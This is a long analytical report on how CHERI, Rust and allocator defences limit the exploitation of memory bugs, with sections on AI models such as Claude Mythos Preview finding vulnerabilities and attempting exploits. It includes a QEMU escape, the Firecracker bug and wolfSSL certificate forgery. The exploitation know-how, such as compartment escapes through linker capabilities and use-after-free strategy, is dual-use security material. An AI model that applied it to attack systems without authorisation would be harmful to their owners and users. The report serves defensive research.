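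The AI systems in DARPA's contest worked on the normal version of Nginx, not roundofthree's port. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of an AI system attacking a CHERI build. The closest case involves a bug that an AI model found in the FreeBSD kernel. Davis (2026), in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, reports that a researcher at Cambridge adapted the first step of the public exploits for this bug to CheriBSD, where it faulted before corrupting any memory. Those exploits were written for ordinary FreeBSD, and a model targeting CheriBSD would have reason to look for a different bug.

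## CHERI in operating system kernels

The FreeBSD overflow that faulted on CheriBSD was in the kernel, where a successful attacker gains control of the whole machine. The FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026) classes it as remote code execution in every supported version of FreeBSD and credits Nicholas Carlini with finding it using Claude. According to Davis, an attacker could only make the machine reboot on CheriBSD.

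In *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Utah examined 439 known vulnerabilities in Linux and FreeBSD. They estimate that CHERI would block 61% of them with revocation in the kernel and 35% without it. CheriBSD's kernel lacked revocation when they did the study in 2025, and there is no sign that it has been added since.

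### Where the 439 bugs came from

FreeBSD had only 101 vulnerabilities over 11 years, so Li and colleagues added 100 Linux vulnerabilities picked at random from those discovered in 2025, and 234 Linux driver vulnerabilities from an earlier study of Rust. At least two people classified each bug by hand, so the results are expert judgements, unlike roundofthree's Nginx results, which came from running the triggers on a CHERI board.

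The two Linux groups add up to 334 bugs, but the paper's tables count 338, with no explanation for the other four. Removing any four bugs would change the overall percentages by less than one point. The paper's text also gives 264 blocked bugs, while the tables give 267. The figures below come from the tables, which are consistent with each other.

| Group | Bugs | Blocked with revocation | Blocked without |
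|---|---|---|---|
| Linux drivers | 234 | 166 (71%) | 89 (38%) |
| Other Linux, mostly the random 2025 sample | 104 | 57 (55%) | 38 (37%) |
| FreeBSD | 101 | 44 (44%) | 27 (27%) |
| All | 439 | 267 (61%) | 154 (35%) |

The second row is the Linux total minus the driver bugs. Driver bugs make up more than half of the sample, and CHERI does best on them, so 61% is probably too high for a typical set of kernel bugs. For FreeBSD, the system that has a working CHERI version, the figure without revocation is only 27%.

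Some of the difference between the two systems may come from what each project records as a vulnerability. Linux developers now assign vulnerability numbers themselves, and to a much wider range of flaws than before. The Linux sample has 60 invalid-pointer bugs and the FreeBSD sample has none. About a quarter of the FreeBSD bugs let someone do something without permission, compared with 3% of the Linux bugs.

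### Causes and symptoms

Li and colleagues labelled each bug by its cause (the programming mistake) and its symptom (what goes wrong as a result, in memory or elsewhere). In one FreeBSD bug, the kernel measures a user's buffer and then copies it, and an attacker can swap in a smaller buffer between the two steps. The cause is a race condition, in which the outcome depends on the timing of events, and the symptom is an out-of-bounds read. CHERI stops the read but doesn't prevent the race.

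| Symptom | Bugs | Blocked by CHERI? |
|---|---|---|
| Use after free | 113 | Only with revocation |
| Out-of-bounds access | 94 | Yes |
| Invalid pointer | 60 | Yes |
| Access-control violation | 36 | No |
| Uninitialised memory | 31 | No |
| Other departure from intended behaviour | 28 | No |
| Resource leak | 24 | No |
| Kernel never gives up the processor | 24 | No |
| Double free | 14 | No |
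| Exception or deliberate shutdown | 14 | No |
| Control-flow violation | 1 | No |

CHERI's protection against race bugs depends heavily on revocation. Of the 68 bugs caused by races, 47 end in a use after free. CHERI blocks 55 of the 68 with revocation but only eight (12%) without it, although the paper's text gives the latter figure as 19%.

Counting the 60 invalid-pointer bugs overstates CHERI's benefit, because the most common invalid pointer is a null pointer, which usually causes a crash with or without CHERI, as it did in Nginx. Without these bugs, CHERI blocks 207 of the 439 (47%) with revocation and 94 (21%) without it. But some invalid pointers give an attacker access to sensitive kernel data, so the real benefit is between the figures that include these bugs and those that exclude them.

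### Why the kernel has no revocation

CheriBSD already revokes stale pointers in ordinary programs, but doing this in the kernel is harder. The kernel allocates and frees memory constantly. Linux, for example, allocates memory for every network packet. Freed memory would quickly fill the quarantine, so the system would have to sweep often. Sweeping also requires a pause to inspect the registers of running threads, and in the kernel this pause would affect the whole machine. Li and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether a practical scheme is possible.

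The kernel also allocates memory through several layers, and a stale pointer can survive at any of them. *PoisonCap* (2026), a proposal for more efficient revocation, gives this as a reason kernels need support for layered allocators, but leaves the kernel to future work.

The CheriBSD (2026) release notes of 24 July don't list kernel revocation among the new features, and the plan for standard FreeBSD doesn't include it either. *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI* (Davis, 2026) describes a project to include CHERI support in FreeBSD 16, with bounds checking in both the kernel and ordinary programs but revocation only in ordinary programs. The developers expect to write the revocation patches between March and June 2027. By June 2026, their CHERI kernel could boot and run existing FreeBSD programs. Davis sorted that month's 12 FreeBSD security advisories by whether CHERI would fix them,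 and marked the temporal-safety fixes as hypothetical.

The 35% estimate is therefore the relevant one for a kernel that an assessor could install today, and a use after free is still a promising bug to look for. But the attacker can't forge pointers and has to use the genuine ones in whatever object replaces the freed one.

Even the 61% figure depends on better revocation than CHERI has now. Li and colleagues count every use after free as blocked, but *CHERI-D* points out that the current scheme doesn't block them all. A kernel could still leak a freed object's contents, as Nginx did with CPV11. Revocation also doesn't cover pointers to a program's fixed data, which matters in a kernel that can load and unload drivers while it runs. In one Linux bug, a video driver's delayed task could still use the driver's data after the kernel had unloaded the driver.

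### What gets through

CHERI has no check for double frees, although a hardened allocator can catch them. It also does not stop uninitialised reads, such as one of Calif's two Mac bugs. Revocation would make these reads less useful to an attacker by invalidating old heap pointers left in the memory, but it would not remove passwords or other plain data.

Resource leaks and endless loops mostly let an attacker exhaust or freeze the machine. Missing permission checks can be more valuable to an attacker. In one Linux driver, a missing check let any user end other users' connections to storage devices. In FreeBSD, another missing check let a privileged process inside a jail, FreeBSD's form of isolation, change its root directory. CHERI's pointer checks would not stop either bug, because neither involves a bad pointer.

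The single control-flow violation is an unusual case in FreeBSD's virtual network driver. The driver trusted a structure supplied by a user, including its function pointers. Li and colleagues say CHERI can't enforce control flow when the kernel uses user input directly.

Capabilities with overly wide bounds are another risk, though none of the 439 bugs depends on them. A kernel, unlike an ordinary program, has capabilities that cover all of memory. FreeBSD's kernel can reach all physical memory through a region called the direct map, and drivers often use a routine that converts a physical address into a pointer to that region. In CheriBSD, the resulting capability covers the whole region. The developers added a safer version of the routine that limits the capability to a single page, but it had replaced only 107 of 401 uses. An attacker who found a logic error near one of the remaining uses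 might get a capability to the whole direct map without having to forge one.

Some kernel code also widens bounds to get from one field of an object to the rest of it. Elsewhere the kernel calculates bounds from a length, and if an attacker could influence that length, the hardware would enforce the wrong bounds.

Li and colleagues stress that CHERI blocks the most severe symptoms, the out-of-bounds accesses and invalid pointers that give attackers read and write primitives and then higher privileges. This is a fair point, since many of the surviving bugs only hang or crash the kernel. But their tables don't rate bugs by severity, and a use after free can also produce strong primitives. Joly and Amar listed use-after-free bugs as significantly harder to exploit under CHERI, but still exploitable without further defences. The claim about severity is much stronger for a kernel with revocation.

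### CHERI and Rust on the same driver bugs

The driver bugs allow a direct comparison, because some of the same researchers had already judged how Rust would affect them. They estimate that Rust would prevent 84% and CHERI 70%, or 38% without revocation. (They round down, so CHERI's 166 out of 234 appears as 70% rather than 71%.)

| Symptom | Bugs | CHERI with revocation | CHERI without | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
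| Use after free | 77 | 77 | 0 | 75 |
| Out-of-bounds access | 49 | 49 | 49 | 45 |
| Invalid pointer | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Resource leak | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Double free | 13 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Uninitialised memory | 11 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All other symptoms | 30 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 234 | 166 | 89 | 198 |

Rust does better mainly because it can prevent the mistake that causes a bug, even when the symptom isn't a bad memory access. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each object, which rules out most double frees and all the resource leaks in the sample. These two kinds account for 26 of the 38 bugs that Rust prevents and CHERI doesn't. Leaks are of little use to an attacker who wants control of the machine, so Rust's advantage over CHERI with revocation is smaller than the difference in bug counts. Without revocation, CHERI is far behind Rust, mostly because of the 77 use-after-free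 bugs.

CHERI also blocks six bugs that Rust would miss. In one, a driver kept using stored data about a USB device after someone removed it. A programmer could make the same mistake in Rust, because the faulty assumption is in code that accesses hardware directly, where the compiler can't determine how long the data is valid. CHERI with revocation would invalidate the stale pointer regardless of what the programmer had assumed.

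Both sets of figures describe hypothetical kernels. Rust's 84% assumes that all the drivers have been rewritten, and some of it depends on overflow checks that developers often switch off in released software. Li and colleagues argue that CHERI needs much less work. Making the FreeBSD kernel use capabilities for all its pointers took about seven months and 16,850 lines of changes, after years of earlier work on CHERI support. Many drivers needed only a couple of changed lines. They didn't measure the effort for Rust in the same way, but recompiling an old driver with small corrections is plainly less work than rewriting it.

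### Microsoft's estimate

Joly and Amar, security researchers at Microsoft, estimated that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety vulnerabilities the company received in 2019. This estimate measures something different from the Utah figure of 61%, although the two percentages are close.

*Mon CHÉRI* (Gülmez, Englund and colleagues, 2024) breaks Microsoft's figure into parts. CHERI in its default form would have stopped 31%, and revocation would have added 24%, for a total of 55%. At least another 12% would have needed protection against uninitialised memory, which CHERI doesn't provide. That brings the total to 67%. Microsoft (2022) also published a figure of around 43% for CHERI's bounds checks together with existing mitigations. This matches the sum of 31% and 12%, so the existing mitigations were probably compiler and allocator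 features that clear memory before use.

Microsoft counted only memory-safety bugs, whereas the Utah sample also includes missing permission checks and endless loops. CHERI with revocation blocks 86% of the 312 memory errors in the Utah sample. Invalid pointers don't explain the large gap between 86% and 55%, because leaving them out only reduces the 86% to 82%.

Type confusion may explain part of it. Gülmez and colleagues report that type confusion made up 14% of Microsoft's memory-safety bugs in 2019. CHERI doesn't check types, but the Utah method records a type confusion by its symptom, so one that leads to an out-of-bounds write counts as blocked. Microsoft's products also include browsers, where attackers can use scripts to arrange objects in memory, which gives them more ways to exploit a type confusion without going out of bounds.

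Neither percentage applies to other sets of software, but revocation adds a lot in both estimates, 24 percentage points in Microsoft's sample and 26 in the Utah one.

### Blocked bugs and prevented attacks

An attacker doesn't need a random bug to work, only one that suits their goal. Suppose an attacker knows of *n* exploitable bugs and CHERI blocks each with probability *b*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

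1 − *b*^*n*

With *b* at 0.61 and five bugs, this is about 92%. So a defence that blocks most bugs may stop very few attackers who have several bugs to choose from. The calculation is too pessimistic if many of the surviving bugs only freeze the machine, as in the Utah sample.

CHERI can also prevent a larger share of attacks than of bugs, because many attacks need a chain of bugs. If CHERI blocks 35% of bugs and an attack needs three particular ones, the chance that all three remain exploitable is 0.65³, or about 27%. Davis gives the example of a heap overflow in Google's WebP image library that attackers used to install the Pegasus spyware on phones without any action by the victim. CHERI stops the overflow with no changes to the library's code. The attackers would have needed another way into the phone before they could use any later step, although they might have had another bug ready.

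Counting bugs also gives a memory leak the same weight as an overflow that lets an attacker take over a server. A blocked kernel bug usually still crashes the kernel, which stops everything on the machine. A hospital or a power company might care about a crash nearly as much as a takeover.

If an assessment assigns an AI model one kernel bug per task, the model would fail roughly one more task for each bug that CHERI blocks. The loss might be much smaller if the model can search the whole kernel, because it could look for missing permission checks instead of overflows.

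### When compartments fail

CHERI can also limit the damage from bugs that get past its memory checks. A program can run a risky component in a compartment that holds only the capabilities the component needs, so an attacker who takes over the component doesn't gain control of the rest of the program. Davis suggests that compartments might one day let a faulty kernel component fail without crashing the machine.

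*A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (January 2026) tests compartments inside ordinary programs. In its threat model, the attacker already controls a library in one compartment, perhaps because someone tampered with it before the victim installed it, and tries to reach secrets in the main program. The kernel isn't the target, and the attacker can't make system calls directly.

A compartment is only as tight as the set of capabilities that code inside it can reach. If the library obtains one capability to a piece of memory, it can also use any capabilities stored there, and any stored in the memory they lead to. One careless handover can therefore expose most of the program. The researchers found four ways in which this happened:

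| What failed | Morello Linux | CheriBSD with its protections on |
|---|---|---|
| The program left old capabilities on a shared stack | Escape | Blocked by separate stacks |
| The linker gave out capabilities meant for its own use | Escape | Escape |
| Freed heap memory still contained old capabilities | Escape | Escape |
| The library kept pointers to memory it had freed | Escape | Blocked by revocation |

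The linker loads libraries and connects them to the program, so it needs access to all of them. When a library made an ordinary request, the linker returned a reference to one of its own internal records, which contained capabilities for every loaded library and the main program. The linker could have sealed the reference so that the library could hand it back later but not look inside. Using this flaw on CheriBSD, the researchers read a private encryption key that the library should not have been able to see. Other secrets might be harder to find, because this key was in an easily recognisable text format and the researchers already knew roughly where to look.

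The heap problem comes from an allocator that doesn't clear memory before giving it to a new owner. Revocation doesn't help if the leftover capability points to an object that is still in use, because that capability isn't stale. The researchers recommend clearing freed memory or giving untrusted code a separate allocator, both of which would slow programs down.

In all four cases the processor enforced the bounds and permissions correctly, and the researchers blame the system software. CheriBSD's July 2026 release notes describe library compartments as ["neither complete nor intended to be secure"]. The kernel's direct map has a similar weakness, because its protection also depends on trusted code not handing out a capability wider than needed.

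To escape a compartment this way, an attacker needs to read the linker and allocator closely and work out which capabilities each one passes on, and experience building heap overflows does little to prepare them for that.

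## Rust in Android and Firecracker

CHERI and memory tagging catch invalid memory accesses while a program runs. Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could make them, so an attacker often has no memory bug to start from. The bugs that remain come mainly from code marked `unsafe`, which the compiler can't fully check. Android and Firecracker, Amazon's open-source program for running virtual machines, provide some of the best evidence on how common these bugs are and what an attacker can do with them.

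### What the compiler checks

Every value in a Rust program has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but the reference can't outlive the value. A value can have many readers or one writer at any moment, but not both.

In a Rust version of the chat server, these rules would prevent the stale session record, because the compiler would reject the program if logging out destroyed the record while other code still held a reference to it. The compiler can't catch the oversized display name, because the name's length isn't known until a user sends it, so Rust checks array bounds at run time. Copying a 500-byte name into a 32-byte array makes the program panic, which means it stops in a controlled way. The attacker may have crashed part of the server but hasn't changed the session record.

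Unsafe Rust lets the programmer do a few extra things, most importantly follow a raw pointer, which may not point to valid data, and call functions that the compiler can't check. Rust's usual rules still apply to everything else in an unsafe block. Vander Stoep (2025) says in *Rust in Android*, a post for Google's security blog, that many people wrongly believe unsafe code turns off most of Rust's checks.

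An operating system needs some unsafe code. A driver controls a device by writing to addresses that the hardware's designers chose, and the compiler has no information about what is there. Calls into C cause a similar problem. The declaration of a C function gives the types of its arguments, but not how long a pointer stays valid or who should free the memory. The Rust programmer has to find out these rules and follow them correctly.

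Programmers usually wrap an unsafe operation in a safe function that checks the conditions the operation requires, and the rest of the program uses only the wrapper. This keeps the unsafe code small enough for reviewers to examine closely. But a mistake in the surrounding safe code can still break the assumptions the operation relies on.

### Android in 2025

Memory-safety bugs fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. Vander Stoep compares this with an industry norm of 70%. The count covers Google's own code and third-party code, in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust. He published the figure in November but expected it to change little by the end of the year, because Android allows 90 days for patches.

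The 20% figure shows that over four-fifths of the known vulnerabilities had a cause other than memory bugs. It doesn't show by itself that Android has fewer memory bugs, because a share can also fall when other kinds of bug become more common. Google reached this figure mostly by changing the language of new code while leaving much of the old C and C++ in place. In the first three quarters of 2025, its Android developers added slightly more lines of Rust than of C++, net of deletions.

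Rust also seems to make development easier, which affects how far it will spread. Google's developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review.

### One bug in five million lines

Android had about 5 million lines of Rust by then, and Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them. The density is simple to work out:

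1 bug ÷ 5 million lines = 0.2 bugs per million lines

Google's historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million lines. That is about 5,000 times the Rust figure, though Vander Stoep claims only a more than 1,000-fold reduction.

A single bug can't fix the rate very precisely. Suppose bugs turn up independently and at a constant rate, so that the number found follows a Poisson distribution with mean *λ*. The chance of finding at most one bug is

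e^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ*)

If the expected number of bugs is *λ*, the chance of finding at most one is (1 + *λ*)e^(−*λ*), which falls to 2.5% when *λ* is 5.57. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−*λ*), which falls to 2.5% when *λ* is 0.025. The 95% interval for *λ* therefore runs from 0.025 to 5.57, and its upper end is about 220 times its lower end.

About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, or roughly 200,000 lines. The one known bug was in unsafe code, so the same calculation works for those lines alone:

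| Code | Lines | Bugs per million lines | 95% interval | Times lower than C and C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Rust | 5 million | 0.2 | 0.005 to 1.1 | 900 to 200,000 |
| Unsafe Rust only | 200,000 | 5 | 0.13 to 28 | 36 to 7,900 |

The second row is the better test of the old suspicion that unsafe Rust is as prone to vulnerabilities as C. If it were, the 200,000 lines of unsafe Rust should have produced about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google knew of one.

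The intervals account for chance but not for undiscovered bugs, and attackers and researchers have had far longer to search Android's C and C++ code than its Rust. If Google had found only one in 20 of the memory bugs in its Rust, the true density would be 4 per million lines, still 250 times lower than for C and C++. The comparison also slightly understates Rust's advantage, because the one bug found never reached a public release, and counting only released code would give Rust a density of zero.

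Rust's advantage in Android is very probably real and large, but one bug is far too little evidence for a figure as precise as "5,000 times safer". Finding a few more bugs would change the estimate a lot, and AI models that can search the whole codebase may well find them.

### The overflow that Scudo stopped

The one bug, CVE-2025-48530, was a linear overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library for decoding images. FORCEDENTRY also began with an overflow in an image decoder. Google fixed the CrabbyAVIF overflow before release but still gave it a CVE number so that the patch would get high priority.

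The overflow would not have been exploitable on a phone that used Scudo, Android's standard allocator. Scudo surrounds its secondary allocations, the larger blocks of memory, with guard pages that the program has no permission to read or write. A linear overflow hits a guard page and crashes the program before it reaches another object, and the attacker can't prevent this by guessing a tag or leaking a secret.

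Scudo doesn't surround every small object with guard pages, and a bug that lets the attacker jump to a distant address could skip over them. Not every Android phone uses Scudo, although Google wants to make it mandatory for its partners. The allocator also determined what an attacker could do with the use-after-free bugs in roundofthree's Nginx tests. If an assessment gave a model the CrabbyAVIF bug on a system with a different allocator, the model might write an exploit that works there but would fail on a Pixel.

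The guard pages also helped Google find the bug by turning silent corruption into a crash. But the crash report didn't show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response. Google has since fixed the reports.

### A virtual machine monitor

A virtual machine monitor runs virtual machines, called guests, and isolates them from the host computer and from each other. Cloud companies depend on this isolation because a guest may belong to an attacker. On 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a memory-corruption bug in a production virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. They named neither the monitor nor the language.

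The bug is in an unsafe operation and lets a malicious guest write out of bounds in the host process's memory. Carlini and colleagues say it would be easy to turn into a denial-of-service attack and could conceivably form part of a longer exploit chain. Mythos Preview failed to build a working exploit.

On the same day, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. Firecracker's developers use Rust, so it is tempting to treat the two announcements as one story. The details mostly fit:

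| | Carlini and colleagues | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Unnamed monitor in a memory-safe language | Firecracker |
| Flaw | A guest can write out of bounds in the host process | A guest can trigger an out-of-bounds write in the monitor |
| Crash | Easy | Possible |
| Code execution on the host | The model didn't achieve it | Possible, with additional preconditions |
| Patch | None yet | Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 |

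Only the last row disagrees, which would make sense if Anthropic's researchers wrote their account shortly before the fix came out. Some later evidence comes from Anthropic's (2026) public list of vulnerabilities that its models have found, which included CVE-2026-5747 by November. No other monitor of this kind appears among the published entries, although Anthropic withholds the details of many findings until their disclosure periods end.

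In April, Anthropic had also published a cryptographic hash of its exploit code for the unnamed bug, so that it could later prove what it had found. Matching that hash to the Firecracker bug would confirm that the two bugs are the same, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a match. The hashes in its list are a different length, and Anthropic doesn't specify there which Claude model found the Firecracker bug. The two are probably the same bug, though nobody has confirmed it, so a count of AI discoveries in memory-safe software that includes both would probably count one bug twice.

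### How the Firecracker bug got past Rust

Guests communicate with Firecracker's virtual devices through queues in memory. A guest sets a queue's size and location while starting the device, and the monitor then activates the device. In the vulnerable versions, a guest could still change these settings after activation. According to Anthropic, changing the queue size at that point lets the guest cause an out-of-bounds access on the host.

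The fix makes Firecracker reject queue changes outside the proper stage of start-up. Its older way of connecting devices already enforced this order, but the newer, PCI-based one did not. Rust's compiler does not check this kind of rule about the order of events. If this is the bug that Mythos Preview found, an unsafe operation performed the bad write, but the mistake that allowed it was in the surrounding logic.

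An attacker needs root access inside the guest, which cloud customers often have on their own virtual machines. The operator must also have turned on the PCI option, which is off by default. According to AWS, running code on the host would also require something else, such as a custom guest kernel or particular settings for snapshots (saved copies of a running machine). AWS says none of its own services were affected. Firecracker runs each virtual machine in a separate process, so an attacker who caused a crash would mainly be crashing their own machine.

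These conditions might explain why Mythos Preview got no further, if it was working on this bug, but Carlini and colleagues don't say where the attempt failed. The failure is also just one model's result on one bug, so it is weak evidence that Rust makes exploits harder to write.

A similar attack on QEMU, a monitor written in C, went much better. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how Claude, after a few prompts, found a way out of a QEMU virtual machine and wrote about 1,500 lines of code that opened the Calculator app on the host. The Firecracker bug lets an attacker write to memory, and the obstacle may have been the lack of a way to leak addresses. QEMU also emulates many more devices than Firecracker, which gives an attacker more to work with, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the language.

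X41 (2023), a security company, audited rust-vmm, a set of Rust libraries that Firecracker and other virtual machine monitors share. It found no vulnerability with a direct security impact, even though several auditors independently reviewed the same code. The Firecracker bug entered the program later, in version 1.13.0, so the two findings don't conflict. The audit suggests that a model looking for memory bugs in well-written Rust may do better to start with recent code and missing checks than with the shared libraries.

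### Rust in the Linux kernel

The first CVE for Rust code in the Linux kernel, CVE-2025-68260, came in December 2025. The bug was in the Rust version of Binder, the driver that Android apps use to communicate with each other. An unsafe operation removed items from a linked list, on the assumption that an item was either in that list or in no list. Elsewhere, the driver moved the items to a temporary list before releasing the lock that protected them. Two threads could then change the same pointers at once, which corrupted the list and could crash the kernel.

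As in Firecracker, the unsafe operation relied on a rule that other code broke. The developers fixed Binder by changing the code that moved the items, not the unsafe removal. Both cases make the 4% figure for unsafe code in Android a little misleading, because an auditor who read only the unsafe blocks would see a reasonable assumption and could easily miss the code that violates it.

The known effect in Binder was a crash, so this record isn't evidence that an attacker could take over a phone. But it does point to a gap in Li and colleagues' estimate of how many Linux driver bugs Rust would prevent. They looked only at bugs in existing drivers, so they couldn't count new mistakes programmers make when rewriting those drivers in Rust.

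### C code underneath, and bugs with no memory error

A Rust program usually runs on top of a lot of C code. Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that lets it use the processor's support for virtual machines. Wilhelm (2021), then at Project Zero, described a bug in KVM and how he exploited it. He expected monitors like Firecracker to avoid most of the bugs found in C monitors, but writing the monitor in Rust doesn't prevent bugs in the kernel code below it.

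*ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* describes another example from 2026, a race condition in KVM's code for Arm processors that let an attacker inside a guest run code in the host's kernel. Its testers found that Firecracker has given guests access to the vulnerable component since version 1.13.0. This access alone is not a complete attack through Firecracker, and a strict system-call filter can block it. In the testers' own tool, urunc, such a filter blocked access until they removed it.

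Many programs also mix C and Rust within a single process, including Suricata, which inspects network traffic for attacks. Anthropic lists a high-severity use-after-free that appears in one of Suricata's Rust files, without giving the cause. A crash in a Rust file can begin with a mistake in C, for example if the C code frees an object that the Rust code later uses.

The same list includes a high-severity bug in gitoxide, a Rust version of Git. A malicious repository could run commands on the computer of someone who updated part of it. The attack doesn't corrupt memory, so Rust's checks, memory tagging and CHERI wouldn't stop it. AI models are already finding bugs of this sort in many other programs.

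Unsafe Rust changes the skills an attacker needs to find a bug more than those needed to exploit it. To find the bug, the attacker has to work out what an unsafe operation assumes and then search the safe code for a way to violate that assumption. Once they have an out-of-bounds write, Rust offers little further protection on conventional hardware, and the attacker needs the familiar skills of arranging memory and leaking addresses. A model that does well on tests that supply a bug in C could probably do much of this later work in Rust too. Those tests would not show whether the model could find the bug itself, which Rust makes much harder.

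## Logic bugs and memory corruption in AI-found vulnerabilities

Memory tagging, CHERI and Rust do little about logic bugs. If AI models are much worse at logic bugs than at memory corruption, protecting a system against memory bugs removes most of the threat from AI attackers. Otherwise, a model can switch to logic bugs.

Most of the vulnerabilities that AI developers have published are memory bugs. A bug is published only after somebody decides where to look, a model finds it and somebody confirms that it is real. Exploiting it is a further skill. The choice of where to look could alone explain why most published bugs are memory bugs, even if models were equally good at memory bugs and logic bugs.

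### Why testers looked for memory bugs

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory bugs when they tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They gave four reasons, roughly in order of priority:

- Developers build critical software, such as operating systems and browsers, in C and C++.
- Experts have audited these programs so often that few easy bugs remain, which makes the rest a good test of skill.
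- Memory errors are particularly easy to verify.
- The team had long experience with memory-corruption exploits and could check the results efficiently.

Easy checking and the team's own background would have pushed the search towards memory bugs even if the model had been equally good at all kinds of bugs. None of the reasons given is that the model is better at memory bugs.

Models can also bias which kinds of bugs are found. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. Cloudflare's engineers noticed that models drift towards kinds of attack that have already worked, so they added a stage that sends the model back to areas it has covered thinly. Without a step like this, a model that finds a few memory bugs early could go on to produce a long list of them.

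### Checking whether a bug is real

A tester can confirm a memory error by rebuilding the program with AddressSanitizer and running the input that supposedly triggers the bug. AddressSanitizer stops any program that accesses memory outside a live object. This rule is the same for every C program, so the tester doesn't have to specify what the program is meant to do. When Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all of them were real. AddressSanitizer filters out bugs that a model has imagined, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could use the real ones.

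Logic bugs have no universal rule of this kind. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) describes a flaw in Graylog, a log management program, that let an ordinary user create an access token with an administrator's powers. The server checked whether the user could create tokens for themselves, but not whether they could create one for the administrator. It replied just as it would to a legitimate request. To see the problem, a checker has to know who made the request and whose account the token was for.

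The rule that a logic bug breaks may not appear near the faulty code. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini et al., 2026) gives an example from libvirt, a C library for managing virtual machines. One function changes a setting without first rejecting users who have read-only access. Every line of the function is correct on its own, and only someone who knows how the rest of libvirt treats read-only users would notice the missing check.

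People can still write an automatic check, called a success oracle, for whether an attack on a particular logic bug worked. Yang and colleagues built one for each of 132 known flaws. The oracle for a flaw in Graylog counts an attack as successful only if the server has issued a real token for someone else's account. The researchers tested each oracle on a vulnerable and a patched version of the program, and found no wrong verdicts when they reviewed the models' attempts. But they worked from published advisories and patches, which don't exist for a new bug. A model that found a different, equally real flaw in Graylog would get no credit. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) avoids this problem by counting the distinct crashes that a model can trigger, whichever bugs cause them.

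A clear check for success also helps the model while it searches. Cloudflare describes Mythos Preview writing code to trigger a suspected bug, running it, and revising its theory if nothing happens. A crash shows that the bug is real, but a web server's reply may not show whether an attack worked. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, MiniMax M2.5 treated a status code of 200, which normally means success, as proof that its attack had worked, even though the pages displayed a message that access was unauthorised.

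Cloudflare nevertheless saw consistently more false positives in projects written in memory-unsafe languages, though it gives no figures. This may be compatible with Mozilla's 112 real bugs out of 112, because Cloudflare had deliberately tuned its search to over-report and appears to be describing suspicions that no test had yet confirmed. A model can suspect more kinds of bug in C code, and AddressSanitizer can rule out the wrong guesses later.

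Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of 6,376 findings by Claude models across all severities. Neither figure is broken down by bug class, so no one outside Anthropic can tell whether logic bugs failed review much more often than memory bugs.

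### The logic bugs Mythos Preview found

Carlini and colleagues report finding many logic bugs in the same tests, but give no total. Those in web applications included complete authentication bypasses that let a stranger become an administrator, and ways to log in without a password or two-factor code. Others were in cryptography libraries, where mistakes in implementing standard methods could let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt traffic. The same work also found the kernel pointer mentioned earlier, which Linux reveals by design and which provides a way around KASLR.

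According to Carlini and colleagues, the model can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. For example, it can identify that a login function is meant to admit only authorised users, even when the code contains a way to bypass the login. Outsiders couldn't check most of this in April because few of the bugs had patches.

One cryptographic flaw has since become public, in wolfSSL, a well-regarded library that billions of devices use. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found this critical logic bug and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, for example to run a convincing copy of a bank's website. A handful of impressive cases can't show how many similar bugs the model missed.

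### The mix in Anthropic's public list

Anthropic publishes a list of vulnerabilities found by its models. On 2 November 2026, it included 95 public CVE records (entries in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities). Four findings had two records each, so there were 91 distinct findings. The table sorts them by the main language of the affected program. The memory column includes two integer errors that probably lead to bad memory accesses.

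| Main language of the program | Memory corruption | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| C or C++ | 63 | 12 |
| Another language | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 64 | 27 |

Memory corruption makes up 70% of the findings, but this mostly reflects which programs Anthropic's models searched. In programs written in other languages, 15 of the 16 findings were unrelated to memory, and the exception was the Firecracker bug.

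The share of logic bugs also depends on how they are defined. Of the 27 findings in the last column, 15 are failures of authentication, authorisation, filtering or cryptography. The other 12 include injection bugs, in which a program treats an attacker's text as a command, and flaws that let an attacker reach the wrong files or hang a server. Logic bugs make up 16% of the list if only the 15 are counted, and 30% if all 27 are.

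WolfSSL is a useful case because it is written in C and can have both logic bugs and memory errors. Seven of the 12 findings in it were cryptographic or certificate flaws, and five were memory errors. This ratio wouldn't hold for a video decoder, because a cryptography library has unusually many security rules to break. But it suggests that models searching C code find logic bugs as well as memory errors.

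The choice of programs strongly affects the severity comparison. The list rates 19 of the 27 other bugs as high or critical (70%), compared with 30 of the 64 memory bugs (47%). But 19 of the memory bugs are in two programs, the office suite LibreOffice and the network analyser Wireshark, and none of those is rated above medium. Without these two programs, the share for memory bugs rises to 67%, so the ratings are weak evidence that the logic bugs models find are more serious than the memory bugs.

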